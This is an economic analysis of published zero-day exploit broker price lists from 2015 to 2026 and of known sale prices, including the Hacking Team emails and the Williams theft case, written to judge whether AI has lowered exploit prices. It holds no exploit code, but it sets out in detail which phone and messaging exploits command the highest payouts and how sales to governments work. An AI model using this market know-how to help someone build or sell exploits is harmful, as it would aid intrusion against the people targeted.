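# Exploit broker price lists as evidence about the zero-day market and the effect of AI

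## How exploit brokers buy, and what a published price means

Exploit brokers are companies that buy secret methods of breaking into phones, computers and software and resell them, mostly to governments. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is working code that uses one or more vulnerabilities to break into a system. Brokers want zero-days, a term that covers both vulnerabilities the software's maker does not yet know about, and so has not fixed, and exploits for them. The trade is mostly private, but since 2015 three brokers, Zerodium, Crowdfense and Operation Zero, have published the prices they offer.

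If AI makes vulnerabilities easier to find, more people should have exploits to sell, and brokers should be able to offer less for them. The published price lists show no obvious fall. SecurityWeek reported that the highest offer on Zerodium's first list, in November 2015, was $500,000 for an iPhone exploit. In April 2026, Crowdfense was offering $5 million to $7 million for exploits that take over an iPhone without any action by its owner, according to broker prices the security company TrendAI compiled for *Edge Under Siege*. But these are list prices, the maximum or range that a broker publicly offers for a type of exploit. They can be far from the sale price, which is what a buyer actually paid for a particular exploit, so the lists may not show whether sale prices have fallen.

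### The steps of a sale

In *Selling 0-days to governments and offensive security companies*, Maor Shwartz (2019), who had closed the brokerage Q-recon, described how a sale usually proceeds. A researcher who has found a vulnerability approaches a buyer and describes what the exploit does, without handing over the code. They negotiate a price and sign a contract before the buyer tests the exploit, and the buyer pays if it passes. Netragard (2010), a firm with its own buying programme, similarly had the researcher accept or reject a price before submitting the code. This order protects the seller, because a buyer who already has the code has little reason to pay for it.

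The agreed price is therefore conditional on the exploit meeting the contract's specification, which covers the software versions it works on, how often it succeeds and how long it takes to run. Shwartz put the usual testing period at 14 days, with up to seven more if the buyer has questions. The buyer can refuse an exploit that falls short. In *Shaping the future 0-day market*, Crowdfense's director, Andrea Zapparoli Manzoni, reported that of every 100 submissions to the company, 75 reach evaluation, 30 testing, 15 approval and 10 delivery, and that customers can use no more than five in real operations.

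Payment often comes in parts. Netragard paid in three equal instalments over three months. Exodus Intelligence, another buyer, offered a first payment and possible further payments for each quarter the exploit still worked, according to Security Affairs. Shwartz says buyers usually pay in full after testing when the price is below $100,000, and split larger sums to share the risk that the software's maker will find and fix the flaw. In *Zero Day Markets with Mark Dowd*, a 2024 episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, co-host Thomas Ptacek said he understood that payments normally stop if that happens. Dowd, who founded the exploit developer Azimuth Security, answered that it depends on the terms the seller has negotiated. Shwartz says some contracts instead require the researcher to supply a replacement.

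Even the price in a signed contract can overstate what the seller receives, because the buyer may pay in instalments and stop once the flaw is fixed. For example, if a buyer agrees to pay $1.5 million in three equal monthly instalments and the flaw is fixed after the first, the researcher receives only $500,000. The risk to the seller is considerable, since important classes of phone exploit last only three to six months, according to Zapparoli Manzoni.

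The broker then resells the exploit. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, found that an exploit may pass through one broker or a chain of them before it reaches its final user. Some brokers take a commission. Q-recon, for example, added 15% to the price for governments and 17% for companies. Others buy an exploit outright and sell it to several clients, or charge a subscription. Zerodium's subscribers paid at least $500,000 a year, according to *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods* (Paganini, 2015). A list price is thus what the broker pays for an exploit, and it does not show how much any government pays. A broker with many subscribers can offer a researcher more than any single subscriber would.

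A bug bounty is a reward that a software maker, or someone acting on its behalf, pays for a vulnerability so that it can be fixed, although brokers also use the name for their own programmes. Apple, for example, offers up to $300,000 for an exploit that runs code in its browser engine and breaks out of the restricted area around it, and $1 million if the researcher carries the attack further. TrendAI runs the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws in many companies' products and reports them to the makers. The researcher's payment does not depend on how long the flaw survives. TrendAI says brokers pay more because the flaw stays secret and usable as a weapon. The podcast's hosts said bounty programmes and brokers buy different products, since a bounty programme will accept partial or unreliable work that no intelligence agency could use. A broker's price for a finished exploit is therefore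 a poor measure of what a newly found flaw is worth.

### The three brokers

Chaouki Bekrar founded Zerodium in 2015 and based it in Washington, DC. He had earlier run Vupen, an exploit seller whose clients included the US National Security Agency, as a freedom-of-information request showed in 2013. PYMNTS's *Zerodium Puts Security Hacks Up For Sale* reports that Bekrar told CNN Money Zerodium's customers were major corporations and government organisations from Western countries. But Zerodium's profile of itself mentioned only "a very limited number of eligible government institutions" and said that the company used no resellers.

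Crowdfense was founded in 2017 and is based in the United Arab Emirates. Zapparoli Manzoni, an Italian, was its public face in its early years. He told CyberScoop, for its article *The zero-day industry tries ‘transparency’ in Dubai*, that the company sold only to countries with a record of respecting human rights, and never to dictatorships. CyberScoop pointed out that the UAE is itself undemocratic and has used zero-day exploits against a human rights activist. The newsletter Intelligence Online had reported that the Emirati and Saudi governments were financing Crowdfense. When asked about this, Zapparoli Manzoni mentioned only "a pool of international investors".

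Operation Zero is the trading name of Matritsa ("Matrix"), a Russian company that Sergey Zelenyuk runs from St Petersburg. OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, blacklisted both the company and Zelenyuk in February 2026. Its notice, *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026), lists the company as established on 27 September 2021. Operation Zero names Russian state-owned companies among its clients, and Zelenyuk has said it resells only to countries outside NATO, as reported in The Insider's *Russian company with government ties offers $4 million bounty*.

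### One list entry, word by word

In its last published price list, Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for an Android exploit that was a full chain, zero-click and persistent. The offer dates from September 2019, when Zerodium's price for Android exploits first passed its price for iPhone exploits, as CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) recorded. "Full chain", "zero-click" and "persistence" are each conditions that the seller must meet.

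"Android" covers phones from many manufacturers, and the differences between them can stop an exploit from working. As a buyer, Dowd would first ask which phones the exploit works on, such as those made by Samsung, Huawei or Xiaomi. Dowd would then ask whether the attacker can tell them apart in advance and what happens on the wrong one, since freezing the phone for five minutes would reveal the attack.

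A full chain is a series of exploits that together take over a whole device. The first usually achieves remote code execution, which means running the attacker's code on a machine from a distance. Modern phones confine that code to a small part of the system, so further exploits have to get it out and give it more access. Dowd illustrated the difficulty with Stagefright, a set of flaws that affected most Android phones and caused great alarm in 2015. The best public researchers of the time did not turn it into a reliable attack by text message, and even if they had, a full chain would have needed another exploit. Commentators had assumed that Stagefright was worth a great deal of money.

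A zero-click attack needs no action by the victim, whereas a one-click attack needs a single action, such as opening a link. In April 2026, Crowdfense listed a zero-click Android chain at $5 million and a one-click chain through the phone version of Chrome at $2 million to $3 million. An exploit's value also depends on conditions that the label leaves out. Dowd gave the example of a zero-click attack that works only if the attacker is already among the victim's trusted contacts, which may lower its value a great deal.

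Persistence is the ability to keep access to a device after it restarts. Without it, the customer loses access at the next reboot and has to attack again, risking discovery each time.

Dowd took "up to $2.5 million" to describe the best possible case, and said that "nearly nothing they come across will actually live up to that". Zerodium's terms support this reading. They presented its payout ranges as "for information only" and reserved them for fully working, reliable exploits that met its highest requirements. The actual sum depended on the popularity and security of the target, the versions the exploit supported, its reliability and whether the chain was complete. The terms did not oblige Zerodium to pay a minimum for an exploit that met only some of these conditions. Zerodium also said that it might pay above its published ranges for exceptional work.

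Much of the labour in building an exploit goes into making it reliable. Shwartz's price estimates assumed an exploit that succeeds about 95% of the time and runs in about three seconds. Dowd said that raising an exploit's success rate from 70% to more than 95%, on a wide range of phones, takes a great deal of engineering and often a very long time. After the sale, the seller generally has to adapt the exploit when a software update adds a modest new defence, though Dowd would not expect a seller to overcome a whole new layer of protection under the same contract. Unless AI can also do the engineering, finding flaws faster makes only the first stage of the work cheaper, and most of what a broker pays for costs as much as before.

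Zerodium also required exclusivity for its listed prices. The researcher could not sell the exploit to anyone else or report it to the software's maker, so part of the $2.5 million was compensation for lost sales. Under the non-exclusive contracts Shwartz described, the researcher sells a licence and can sell it again. Three licences at $800,000 each would bring in $2.4 million, almost as much as the exclusive offer. Someone who knew of only one of those sales would think the exploit had sold for less than a third of the list price. Dowd said in 2024 that sellers still sold many exploits non-exclusively, sometimes to several agencies of the same country. He expected intelligence customers to increasingly resist this, because one careless user can expose an exploit that all of them have paid for.

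### Why a broker publishes prices

Bekrar introduced the 2015 list as a deliberate break with custom: "The first rule of [the] 0days biz is to never discuss prices publicly." The most obvious reason to publish prices anyway is to attract sellers. Researchers had little information for judging an offer. The sources Shwartz listed were hacking competitions, rumours from colleagues who had sold something, and leaks such as the one from the Italian spyware company Hacking Team. SecurityWeek saw the 2015 list as an attempt to attract people who were hunting for bug bounties. Zerodium later made that pitch openly, telling researchers that most bounty programmes "pay very little" and that it paid the highest rewards in the market.

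Brokers also use their lists to show researchers what to work on. When Operation Zero raised its top offer for phone exploits to $20 million in 2023, it cited "high demand on the market", according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits*. Zerodium made temporary offers for particular targets, usually above its normal rates, as described in Security Affairs' *Zerodium offers up to $500,000 for Linux Zero-Day exploits*. Temporary offers are probably a better guide to current demand, because a standing list can stay online after demand has changed. Shwartz warned sellers that a listed price for their type of exploit did not mean anyone was waiting to buy it.

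A published figure can also serve as publicity. Crowdfense (2018) launched with a $10 million budget, which it advertised as the largest bug bounty programme in history, and said it wanted to bring more "professionalism and trust" to the market. Zapparoli Manzoni later added the aims of paying researchers more and cutting out middlemen. These aims may well be sincere, but a new company also needed researchers and governments to hear of it, and a record sum attracts news coverage.

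Publicity of this kind costs almost nothing, because a broker that offers millions for an exploit hardly anyone can build pays only if one arrives, passes the tests and meets every condition. CPO Magazine thought the simplest explanation for Operation Zero's $20 million offer was that the company never meant to pay anything close to it, but also reported Zelenyuk's claim that the market had really moved. Brokers' need to protect their reputations limits exaggeration to some extent. Shwartz described a small circle of buyers and brokers in which trust is essential, and researchers who felt cheated could take their next exploit elsewhere. But the same contracts require sellers to keep quiet, so a researcher who received a fraction of the advertised sum cannot easily say so in public.

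## The published offers from 2015 to 2026

The highest published offer for an iPhone exploit rose from $500,000 in November 2015 to $20 million in September 2023. Much of that increase comes from comparing different brokers' lists. Zerodium's standing iPhone offer never exceeded $2 million, and Crowdfense still offered at most $7 million for an iPhone exploit in April 2026.

The table shows the main offers. Each figure is the most the broker said it would pay, or a range where the broker published one.

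| Date | Broker | Offers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone $500,000; Android $100,000 |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | iPhone $1.5 million; Android $200,000 |
| August 2017 | Zerodium | iPhone $1.5 million zero-click, $1 million one-click; messaging apps $500,000 |
| 2018 | Crowdfense | iPhone or Android $3 million |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone $2 million zero-click, $1.5 million one-click; messaging apps $1 million |
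| 2019 | Crowdfense | iPhone $3 million zero-click, $2.5 million through the browser; Android $3 million zero-click, $2 million through the browser; messaging apps $1.5 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Android $2.5 million zero-click; iPhone $2 million zero-click, $1 million one-click; WhatsApp and iMessage $1.5 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone $5–7 million zero-click; Android $5 million zero-click; full chain sent by text or picture message $9 million |
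| March 2025 | Operation Zero | Telegram $4 million |
| August 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | Any phone, by text message, $20 million; iPhone or Android $15 million |
| November 2025 | Operation Zero | Vulnerabilities in iOS 26 $500,000 |
| April 2026 | Crowdfense | iPhone $5–7 million zero-click; Android $5 million zero-click |

### Zerodium's increases and the cut of 2019

Before publishing a price list, Zerodium ran a contest from 21 September to 31 October 2015 that offered $1 million for an exploit against iOS 9, the iPhone's operating system at the time. One team won. The standing offer that followed in November was $500,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Publishes Prices for Zero-Day Exploits*. Zerodium offered five times as much for an iPhone exploit as for an Android one, although Bekrar had said that attacking an iPhone cost ten times as much. The lowest offers on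 the list were up to $5,000 for flaws in forum software and website management systems.

In September 2016 Zerodium tripled its iPhone offer to $1.5 million. Engadget's *Cybersecurity firm offers $1.5 million for iPhone exploits* (2016) noted that this increase, unlike the contest, was permanent. SecurityWeek reported that the Android offer also doubled, but only to $200,000.

Zerodium redefined the entries in its next revision, which *Zerodium Paying Up to $500K for Mobile Messaging App Vulnerabilities* (Kerner, 2017) dates to 23 August 2017. It split the list into one for mobile devices and another for desktops and servers, and it priced iPhone exploits according to whether the victim had to do anything. A persistent zero-click exploit was worth up to $1.5 million and a one-click version $1 million, according to Wccftech. In January 2019 Zerodium raised these offers to $2 million and $1.5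 million respectively. SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Offers $2 Million for iOS Hacks* also reported that offers for exploits against WhatsApp, iMessage and text messaging had doubled to $1 million.

Eight months later Zerodium cut some of these prices. The one-click iPhone offer went back to its 2017 level of $1 million, and the offer for a one-click iMessage exploit without persistence fell from $1 million to $500,000. But the company kept its zero-click iPhone offer at $2 million and raised its offers for zero-click WhatsApp and iMessage exploits from $1 million to $1.5 million, according to Kovacs in *Zerodium Offers Up to $2.5 Million for Android Exploits*. The falling iPhone prices reported in headlines were therefore for attacks that needed a click, while Zerodium offered as much as before or more for those that did not.

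Zerodium said only that the changes were "in accordance with market trends". Patrick Wardle, an Apple security researcher, told CyberScoop, for its article *Zerodium offers $2.5 million for Android zero-days*, that either demand had fallen, because government agencies and companies were finding their own flaws, or supply had risen, and he guessed supply. The Grugq, a pseudonymous former exploit broker, also thought that too many iPhone exploits were for sale. Some evidence for this had come out a few days earlier, when Google researchers described five iPhone exploit chains, at least one of which had been in use for two years or more. The attackers had infected phones through malicious websites, the kind of attack Zerodium now valued less.

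The $2.5 million Android offer of the same day is harder to interpret as a price increase. According to The Register's *Fancy buying a compact and bijou cardboard box home*, Zerodium had not previously made an offer for a full Android chain. Its earlier Android offers covered attacks through Chrome and exploits that gain more access to the phone, for no more than $500,000 each. The 2015 list did include a remote takeover of an Android phone at $100,000, although without the 2019 conditions. The Grugq suggested that Zerodium was offering so much to get researchers interested in Android. If so, the $2.5 million shows what the broker lacked but is weak evidence of what Android exploits had been selling for.

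In May 2020 Zerodium announced that it would stop buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for two to three months because researchers were submitting so many. This is the strongest sign of oversupply in the record, since a broker short of exploits has no reason to turn sellers away. It also came years before AI could have been responsible. Zerodium kept its $2 million zero-click offer through the pause, and TrendAI gives that figure as its last known price. The maximum offer alone would therefore not have shown that the market for other iPhone exploits was full.

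Zerodium's highest offer then stayed at $2.5 million. SecurityWeek was still quoting that figure in September 2023, and an undated copy of Zerodium's *Exploit Acquisition Program* has the same maximum. The company reportedly removed the contents of its website in January 2025. That ended the longest published series of offers, but it is not evidence that prices fell. Zerodium may have closed or decided to deal with researchers privately.

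### Crowdfense's list and the $20 million offers

Crowdfense entered the market with a higher top price than Zerodium's. It first offered up to $3 million for exploits against iPhones, Android phones, Macs or Windows, which Apple World Today described as the highest public price for such tools. SecurityWeek's *Research Firm Offers $3 Million for iOS, Android 0-Days* reports that in 2019 Crowdfense kept that maximum and offered it for zero-click, persistent chains against iPhones or Android phones.

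In 2024 Crowdfense raised its offers to between $5 million and $7 million for iPhone exploits and $5 million for Android exploits. It also advertised up to $9 million for a zero-click full chain that arrives by text or picture message, as SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reported. TrendAI consulted the list on 4 April 2026 and found the same main iPhone and Android prices as in 2024, though its table has no separate row for the $9 million chain.

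Red Hot Cyber's *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions* (2025) gives Crowdfense's offer for WhatsApp and iMessage exploits as up to $8 million. Security Affairs had given $3 million to $5 million in 2024, and TrendAI's highest figure for an attack through iMessage is $7 million. Crowdfense may have raised its offer for a time, or one of the reports may be wrong.

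Operation Zero's $20 million offer of September 2023 was almost seven times Crowdfense's maximum at the time. Zelenyuk said that the offer might be temporary and that prices depended heavily on which exploits were available, according to Cyber Security News. He also said that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their lists showed and had not updated them. He may well have been right about Crowdfense, as its list was then about four years old and the next revision more than doubled the iPhone maximum. A broker may therefore update its list years after it changes what it pays.

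*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation by AI agents, reports that Operation Zero later cut the offer to $2.5 million, in August 2025, and cites a TechCrunch article from that month. But two days after that article, Red Hot Cyber still gave the offer as $20 million. The compilation also lists a $2 million Zerodium offer for a zero-click Android exploit in January 2019, which The Register's account contradicts. Without better evidence, the reported cut should not count as a fall in prices.

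Operation Zero's other offers do not settle the matter, because they are for different things. In March 2025 it offered up to $500,000 for a one-click exploit against the messaging app Telegram, $1.5 million for a zero-click one and $4 million for a full chain, according to The Insider. In November 2025 it offered up to $500,000 for vulnerabilities in iOS 26, Bloomingbit reported. The $20 million offer was for full chains, not vulnerabilities, so the gap between the two figures does not show that iPhone exploits lost almost all their value.

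In August 2025, Advanced Security Solutions made the second $20 million offer, for exploits that could break into any phone by text message. It was a company in the United Arab Emirates that had started business that month. Red Hot Cyber could not establish who owned it or who its customers were, although the company said on its website that it worked with more than 25 governments and intelligence agencies. It offered up to $2 million for WhatsApp exploits, less than Crowdfense had offered the year before.

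When the US government sanctioned Operation Zero in February 2026, it also named a UAE-linked company called Advance Security Solutions, according to Particle News. That name is almost identical to the name of the other firm that offered $20 million. If they are the same firm, the two $20 million offers may not be independent evidence of what buyers would pay.

Anyone can advertise a price like this. Krebs on Security's *Felons, Fraudsters Flog Offensive Cybersecurity Startup* (2026) investigated IRIS C2, a company whose website advertised possible million-dollar payments for exploits. Two convicted felons ran it, and their recent ventures had included fake intelligence companies. Zerodium and Crowdfense have much longer records as buyers, so their lists deserve more weight than a newcomer's first announcement.

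### How fast the offers grew

The average yearly growth of an offer is (later price ÷ earlier price)^(1/years) − 1. Zerodium's top iPhone offer rose from $500,000 to $2 million in the 38 months (3.17 years) from November 2015 to January 2019, which gives 4^(1/3.17) − 1 = 0.55, or 55% a year. The same method gives much lower figures for Crowdfense. The table uses the top of each range and is not adjusted for inflation.

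| Offer | Period | First price | Last price | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zerodium, iPhone | November 2015 to January 2019 | $500,000 | $2 million | 55% |
| Crowdfense, iPhone, zero-click | 2019 to 2024 | $3 million | $7 million | 18% |
| Crowdfense, Android, zero-click | 2019 to 2024 | $3 million | $5 million | 11% |
| Crowdfense, Android, through Chrome | 2019 to 2024 | $2 million | $3 million | 8% |
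| Crowdfense, iPhone, through Safari | 2019 to 2024 | $2.5 million | $3.5 million | 7% |
| Crowdfense, Chrome on a desktop computer | 2019 to 2026 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | 0% |

These rates depend heavily on the dates chosen. Zerodium's 55% falls to about 24% if the starting point is the $1 million contest, which closed only weeks before the company published its list. Crowdfense offered $3 million as early as 2018, and counting from that year lowers its rates to 15% for iPhones and 9% for Android phones. Counting from 2019 to 2026 gives 13% and 8%, because the offers did not change after 2024. The growth was also uneven. Zerodium raised its iPhone maximum only twice after November 2015, more than two years apart, so the 55% is an average over two business decisions.

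According to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, a 2022 paper by Dellago, Simpson and Woods, "Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers", found that published maximums across the market rose by about 44% a year. The compilation contains errors, so that figure needs some caution, but it is plausible for the early years. Zerodium's iPhone maximum also grew by 44% a year up to September 2019, when the offer was still $2 million. The rate does not fit later offers. At 44% a year, Crowdfense's $3 million offer of 2019 would have reached nearly $19 million by 2024, but the company offered $7 million that year.

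### Why the lists cannot be joined into one series

Brokers offered different prices for similar exploits at the same time, so following Zerodium until its list stops changing and then continuing with another broker can create a false price change. In 2019, Zerodium's maximum for a persistent zero-click iPhone exploit was $2 million and Crowdfense's was $3 million. A series that switched from Zerodium to Crowdfense that year would show a 50% rise that neither company made.

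The growth rate depends even more on which broker's offer ends the series. From Zerodium's $500,000 in November 2015 to Operation Zero's $20 million in September 2023, offers grew 60% a year. If the series ends instead with Crowdfense's $7 million in April 2026, the rate is 29%. A record offer is good publicity for a new broker, so a series of the highest offers at each date will tend to rise whenever a new company enters the market, regardless of what exploits sell for.

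Even a single broker's entries change meaning over time. Zerodium had one iPhone price in 2015 and separate zero-click and one-click prices from 2017. If the original $500,000 offer covered one-click exploits, it should be compared with the $1 million one-click offer of September 2019. Growth would then be 20% a year instead of 44%.

Crowdfense's offers for attacks by message are the most misleading pair to compare, because they cover different products. In 2019 it offered up to $1.5 million for a zero-click exploit that only provided remote code execution through a messaging or text message app. In 2024 it offered up to $9 million for a zero-click full chain sent by text or picture message. The sixfold increase, or 43% a year, therefore includes payment for the extra exploits in a full chain as well as any rise in market prices.

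Changed conditions can also hide part of an increase. Crowdfense's 2019 offers for zero-click phone exploits required persistence, a condition that does not appear in SecurityWeek's account of the 2024 offers or in TrendAI's table. If Crowdfense dropped that requirement, sellers could earn more for less work, and the true increase was larger than 18% or 11% a year.

### Reasons for the increases

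Brokers have usually said that prices rose because phones became harder to break into. Bekrar gave this reason for tripling the iPhone offer in 2016, and told CyberScoop the next year that "the higher the price, the better is the security of the product". Security Affairs gave the same explanation for Crowdfense's increases between 2019 and 2024. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, also argues that prices rise as platforms become harder to exploit, and that they can fall when there are too many exploits of one kind.

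Demand is the other common explanation. When Zerodium began offering $500,000 for messaging app exploits in 2017, Bekrar said that customers wanted them badly and that serious flaws were hard to find because the apps exposed so little code to attackers. Zelenyuk said that government buyers were sometimes ready to pay as much as possible to get an exploit first. Red Hot Cyber mentions both demand and better security as causes of the recent increases.

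Harder targets and stronger demand both push offers up, so a price list alone can't show which caused an increase. Crowdfense's lists narrow the possibilities a little. From 2019 to 2026, its maximum offers stayed at $1.5 million for a Chrome exploit on a desktop computer and $100,000 for a router exploit. Its offers for zero-click phone exploits, which need no action from the victim, rose faster than its offers for attacks through a phone's browser. The cause of the increases, whether security or demand, therefore seems to have affected mainly phones, and zero-click attacks most strongly. General inflation, or a growing number of government customers for every kind of exploit, would probably have raised the desktop and router prices too.

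## Recorded sales compared with the published offers

The few exploits with a known sale price sold for far less than the brokers' highest offers. Those offers are for zero-click full chains for phones, and none of the exploits with a known price is known to have been one, so at least part of the gap may come from comparing different products.

### The Hacking Team emails

The most detailed prices come from the Italian spyware company Hacking Team, whose emails leaked in 2015. Tsyrklevich (2015) used the emails to work out what the company had paid its outside suppliers.

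| Date | Exploit | Seller | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | Flash | Vitaliy Toropov | $45,000, paid as $20,000, $15,000 and $10,000 |
| January 2014 | Flash | Vitaliy Toropov | $40,000, paid as $20,000, $10,000 and $10,000 |
| 2014–15 | Adobe Reader | Netragard | $80,500 |
| April 2015 | Flash | Vitaliy Toropov | $39,000, to be paid as 60%, 20% and 20% |
| May 2015 | Flash | Vitaliy Toropov | Free replacement |

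Toropov was a Russian freelancer who sold exploits for Flash, a browser add-on. A patch closed the flaw less than a month after the April 2015 sale, and Toropov supplied another exploit at no charge. Hacking Team therefore got four Flash exploits for at most $124,000, or $31,000 each, although it never agreed to a price below $39,000.

Asking prices in the emails were often higher than what Hacking Team agreed to pay. Netragard first asked $100,000 for the Adobe Reader exploit, $19,500 more than the final price. Some of that reduction may not have been a discount, because the final price probably excluded a second exploit for escaping the restricted area in which Reader runs. Another broker, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, lowered its price for a Windows exploit by 37%, from $150,000 to $95,000. But Tsyrklevich found signs that this sale never went through. The emails about it stopped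 before testing began, and the broker continued to list the exploit as available, even though the sale was meant to be exclusive. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* nevertheless counts it as a completed sale.

Toropov charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale as for a non-exclusive one, and Hacking Team bought his exploits non-exclusively. Vulnerabilities Brokerage International asked $84,000 for non-exclusive use of a Firefox exploit and $105,000 for exclusive use, only 25% more. No single multiplier can therefore convert a non-exclusive price into one comparable with a broker's list. Based on these two sellers, a $40,000 non-exclusive sale could correspond to an exclusive price of $50,000 or $120,000.

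For ordinary desktop software, these prices were not far below the published offers. In its first list, published four months after the leak, Zerodium offered up to $80,000 for an Adobe Reader exploit and the same for a Flash exploit that also escaped its restricted area, according to the compilation. Hacking Team had paid Netragard almost exactly that for a Reader exploit, though Netragard was a middleman and the researcher presumably received less. Toropov's exclusive price for a Flash exploit would have been $120,000, well above Zerodium's maximum, even though he offered no way out of the restricted area. But there is no record of Hacking Team paying that price.

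The emails contain no iPhone sale to compare with the published offers. Netragard's head, Adriel Desautels, told Hacking Team that an exclusive iPhone exploit could cost more than a million dollars, at least twice Zerodium's first standing offer. He also thought such exploits were overpriced. Vupen, which Bekrar ran before Zerodium, said it sold its iPhone exploits only to certain customers.

### Three other sales

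The compilation also lists other individual sales. Charlie Miller, a security researcher, wrote in 2007 that he had sold a Linux exploit to a US government agency for $50,000. The agency had offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and another agency had offered $10,000. In 2012 *Forbes* reported that the Grugq had brokered the sale of an iPhone exploit to a US government contractor for $250,000, less a 15% commission.

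In March 2016 the FBI paid Azimuth, Dowd's company, $900,000 for a way to bypass the passcode on a locked iPhone. *The Washington Post* named the seller five years later. Zerodium was then offering at most $500,000 for an iPhone exploit, so the FBI paid almost twice the highest price on the best-known list. The two prices are not for the same thing, because the FBI already had the phone and Zerodium wanted attacks that worked remotely. The FBI was also the final user, while a broker has to buy exploits for less than it can sell them for.

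### The Williams case

Azimuth later became part of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the US defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the US government and its allies. Peter Williams, who became Trenchant's general manager in 2024, stole at least eight of its products and sold them to Operation Zero between 2022 and 2025. In February 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. His contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and he received $1.3 million, according to *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia.

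Zetter Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) reports the terms of three contracts from court documents. In April 2022, using the name John Taylor, Williams agreed to sell his first item for about $240,000. In December 2023 he signed a contract for $2 million. In June 2025 he sold another item for $500,000, to be paid as $300,000 followed by two payments of $100,000. In one case he also agreed to provide at least three months of support for $10,000 a month.

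In the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, US Attorney Jeanine Pirro put the loss to Williams's employer from the same theft at a much larger figure, more than $35 million. That figure appears to come from Williams, who told the FBI that two of the eight tools alone were worth about that much, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. Prosecutors asked for $35 million in restitution, but in May 2026 the court set it at $10 million, on top of $1.3 million that Williams had already agreed to pay. Neither the loss estimate nor the restitution is a sale price. Trenchant could sell one tool to several allied governments, so it stood to lose much more than a single buyer would have paid.

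On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury and State Department imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and Zelenyuk. The State Department used a law against the theft of trade secrets that the government had never enforced before, as Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026) noted. It also sanctioned a company in the United Arab Emirates, which Zelenyuk had set up probably in part to get around restrictions on Russian bank accounts, according to the Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). The Treasury said Operation Zero had resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. It also accused the man who runs Advance Security Solutions of materially assisting Zelenyuk, as Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*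 reported. Advance Security Solutions may be the firm behind the second $20 million offer.

### Why $162,500 is not the discounted price of a $20 million exploit

Williams received $1.3 million for eight items, an average of $162,500 each. Operation Zero's $20 million offer is 123 times that average. The compilation uses this ratio to show how far actual payments fall below published offers, but the ratio does not measure a discount.

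The sale is hard to compare with the published offer, mainly because nobody outside the case knows what Williams sold. Lawfare pointed out that the Justice Department has not identified the exploits. Operation Zero's September 2023 announcement offered from $200,000 to $20 million, with the top price for a full chain against a phone. The court document describes the $2 million contract, signed ten weeks later, as "consistent with" that public offer. This is the closest match in the record between a contract and a broker's list, but it is a loose one, since any sum in that range would have fitted.

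Some of the items may have been parts of a chain. The Justice Department calls them "cyber-exploit components", though the State Department calls them zero-day exploits. Dowd said on Security Cryptography Whatever that a working phone chain may now need about five parts, up from three, and that the rest are useless if a critical one is missing. If five of Williams's items made up one chain, the chain would have sold for $812,500 at the average price per item, and the $20 million offer would be about 25 times the sale price instead of 123 times.

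The $1.3 million also leaves out money that Operation Zero had promised but not paid. Including it brings the total to $4 million for eight items, which raises the average to $500,000 and lowers the ratio to 40. Williams confessed in August 2025, after receiving the $300,000 from his last contract but before the final $100,000 was due. The $2 million contract was worth more than all his recorded payments, so he can't have collected the full amount unless the court documents omit some payments. That is possible, because they give his upfront payments as "in excess of" $1.3 million. It is unknown why the rest went unpaid. He may have been caught too early, or some of the exploits may have stopped working.

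The contracts also varied more than an average shows. The three with known terms total $2.74 million, leaving about $1.26 million for the other five items, or roughly $250,000 each. The most expensive item therefore sold for about eight times as much as a typical one. Williams signed his first contract 17 months before Operation Zero announced the $20 million offer, so that sale should not count as a discount from it.

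Finally, the exploits were stolen, which would push their price down. Williams had not paid to develop them, so he would profit at almost any price, and he could hardly shop around openly. Trenchant's own customers could still use the same tools, so the tools were less exclusive than a broker would normally want. Williams's lawyer said he had chosen the products he thought least likely to cause harm, and these may have been worth less. But it is unclear whether Operation Zero knew that John Taylor was Williams. If it thought he was an ordinary researcher, it had less reason to demand a discount for stolen goods.

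### Contest prizes

Prizes at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by TrendAI's Zero Day Initiative, provide another check on the lists. Contestants break into fully updated products for cash, and the organisers publish the results. TrendAI calculated that Crowdfense offers about 20 to 40 times the contest prize for a phone exploit, but only about 2 to 5 times the prize for a home router exploit. It concluded that exploits for routers and similar devices are underpriced for the access they give spies.

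The table recalculates those ratios and adds three more, using Crowdfense's offers as of April 2026. The Exchange and SharePoint prizes are from the 2026 contest, as reported by TrendAI, and the others are from 2023 and 2024.

| Target | Pwn2Own prize | Crowdfense offer | Offer ÷ prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, full chain | $150,000–250,000 | $5–7 million | 20–47 |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | $85,000–200,000 | $1.5 million | 8–18 |
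| Home router | $3,000–25,000 | $50,000 | 2–17 |
| Microsoft SharePoint | $100,000 | $250,000 | 2.5 |
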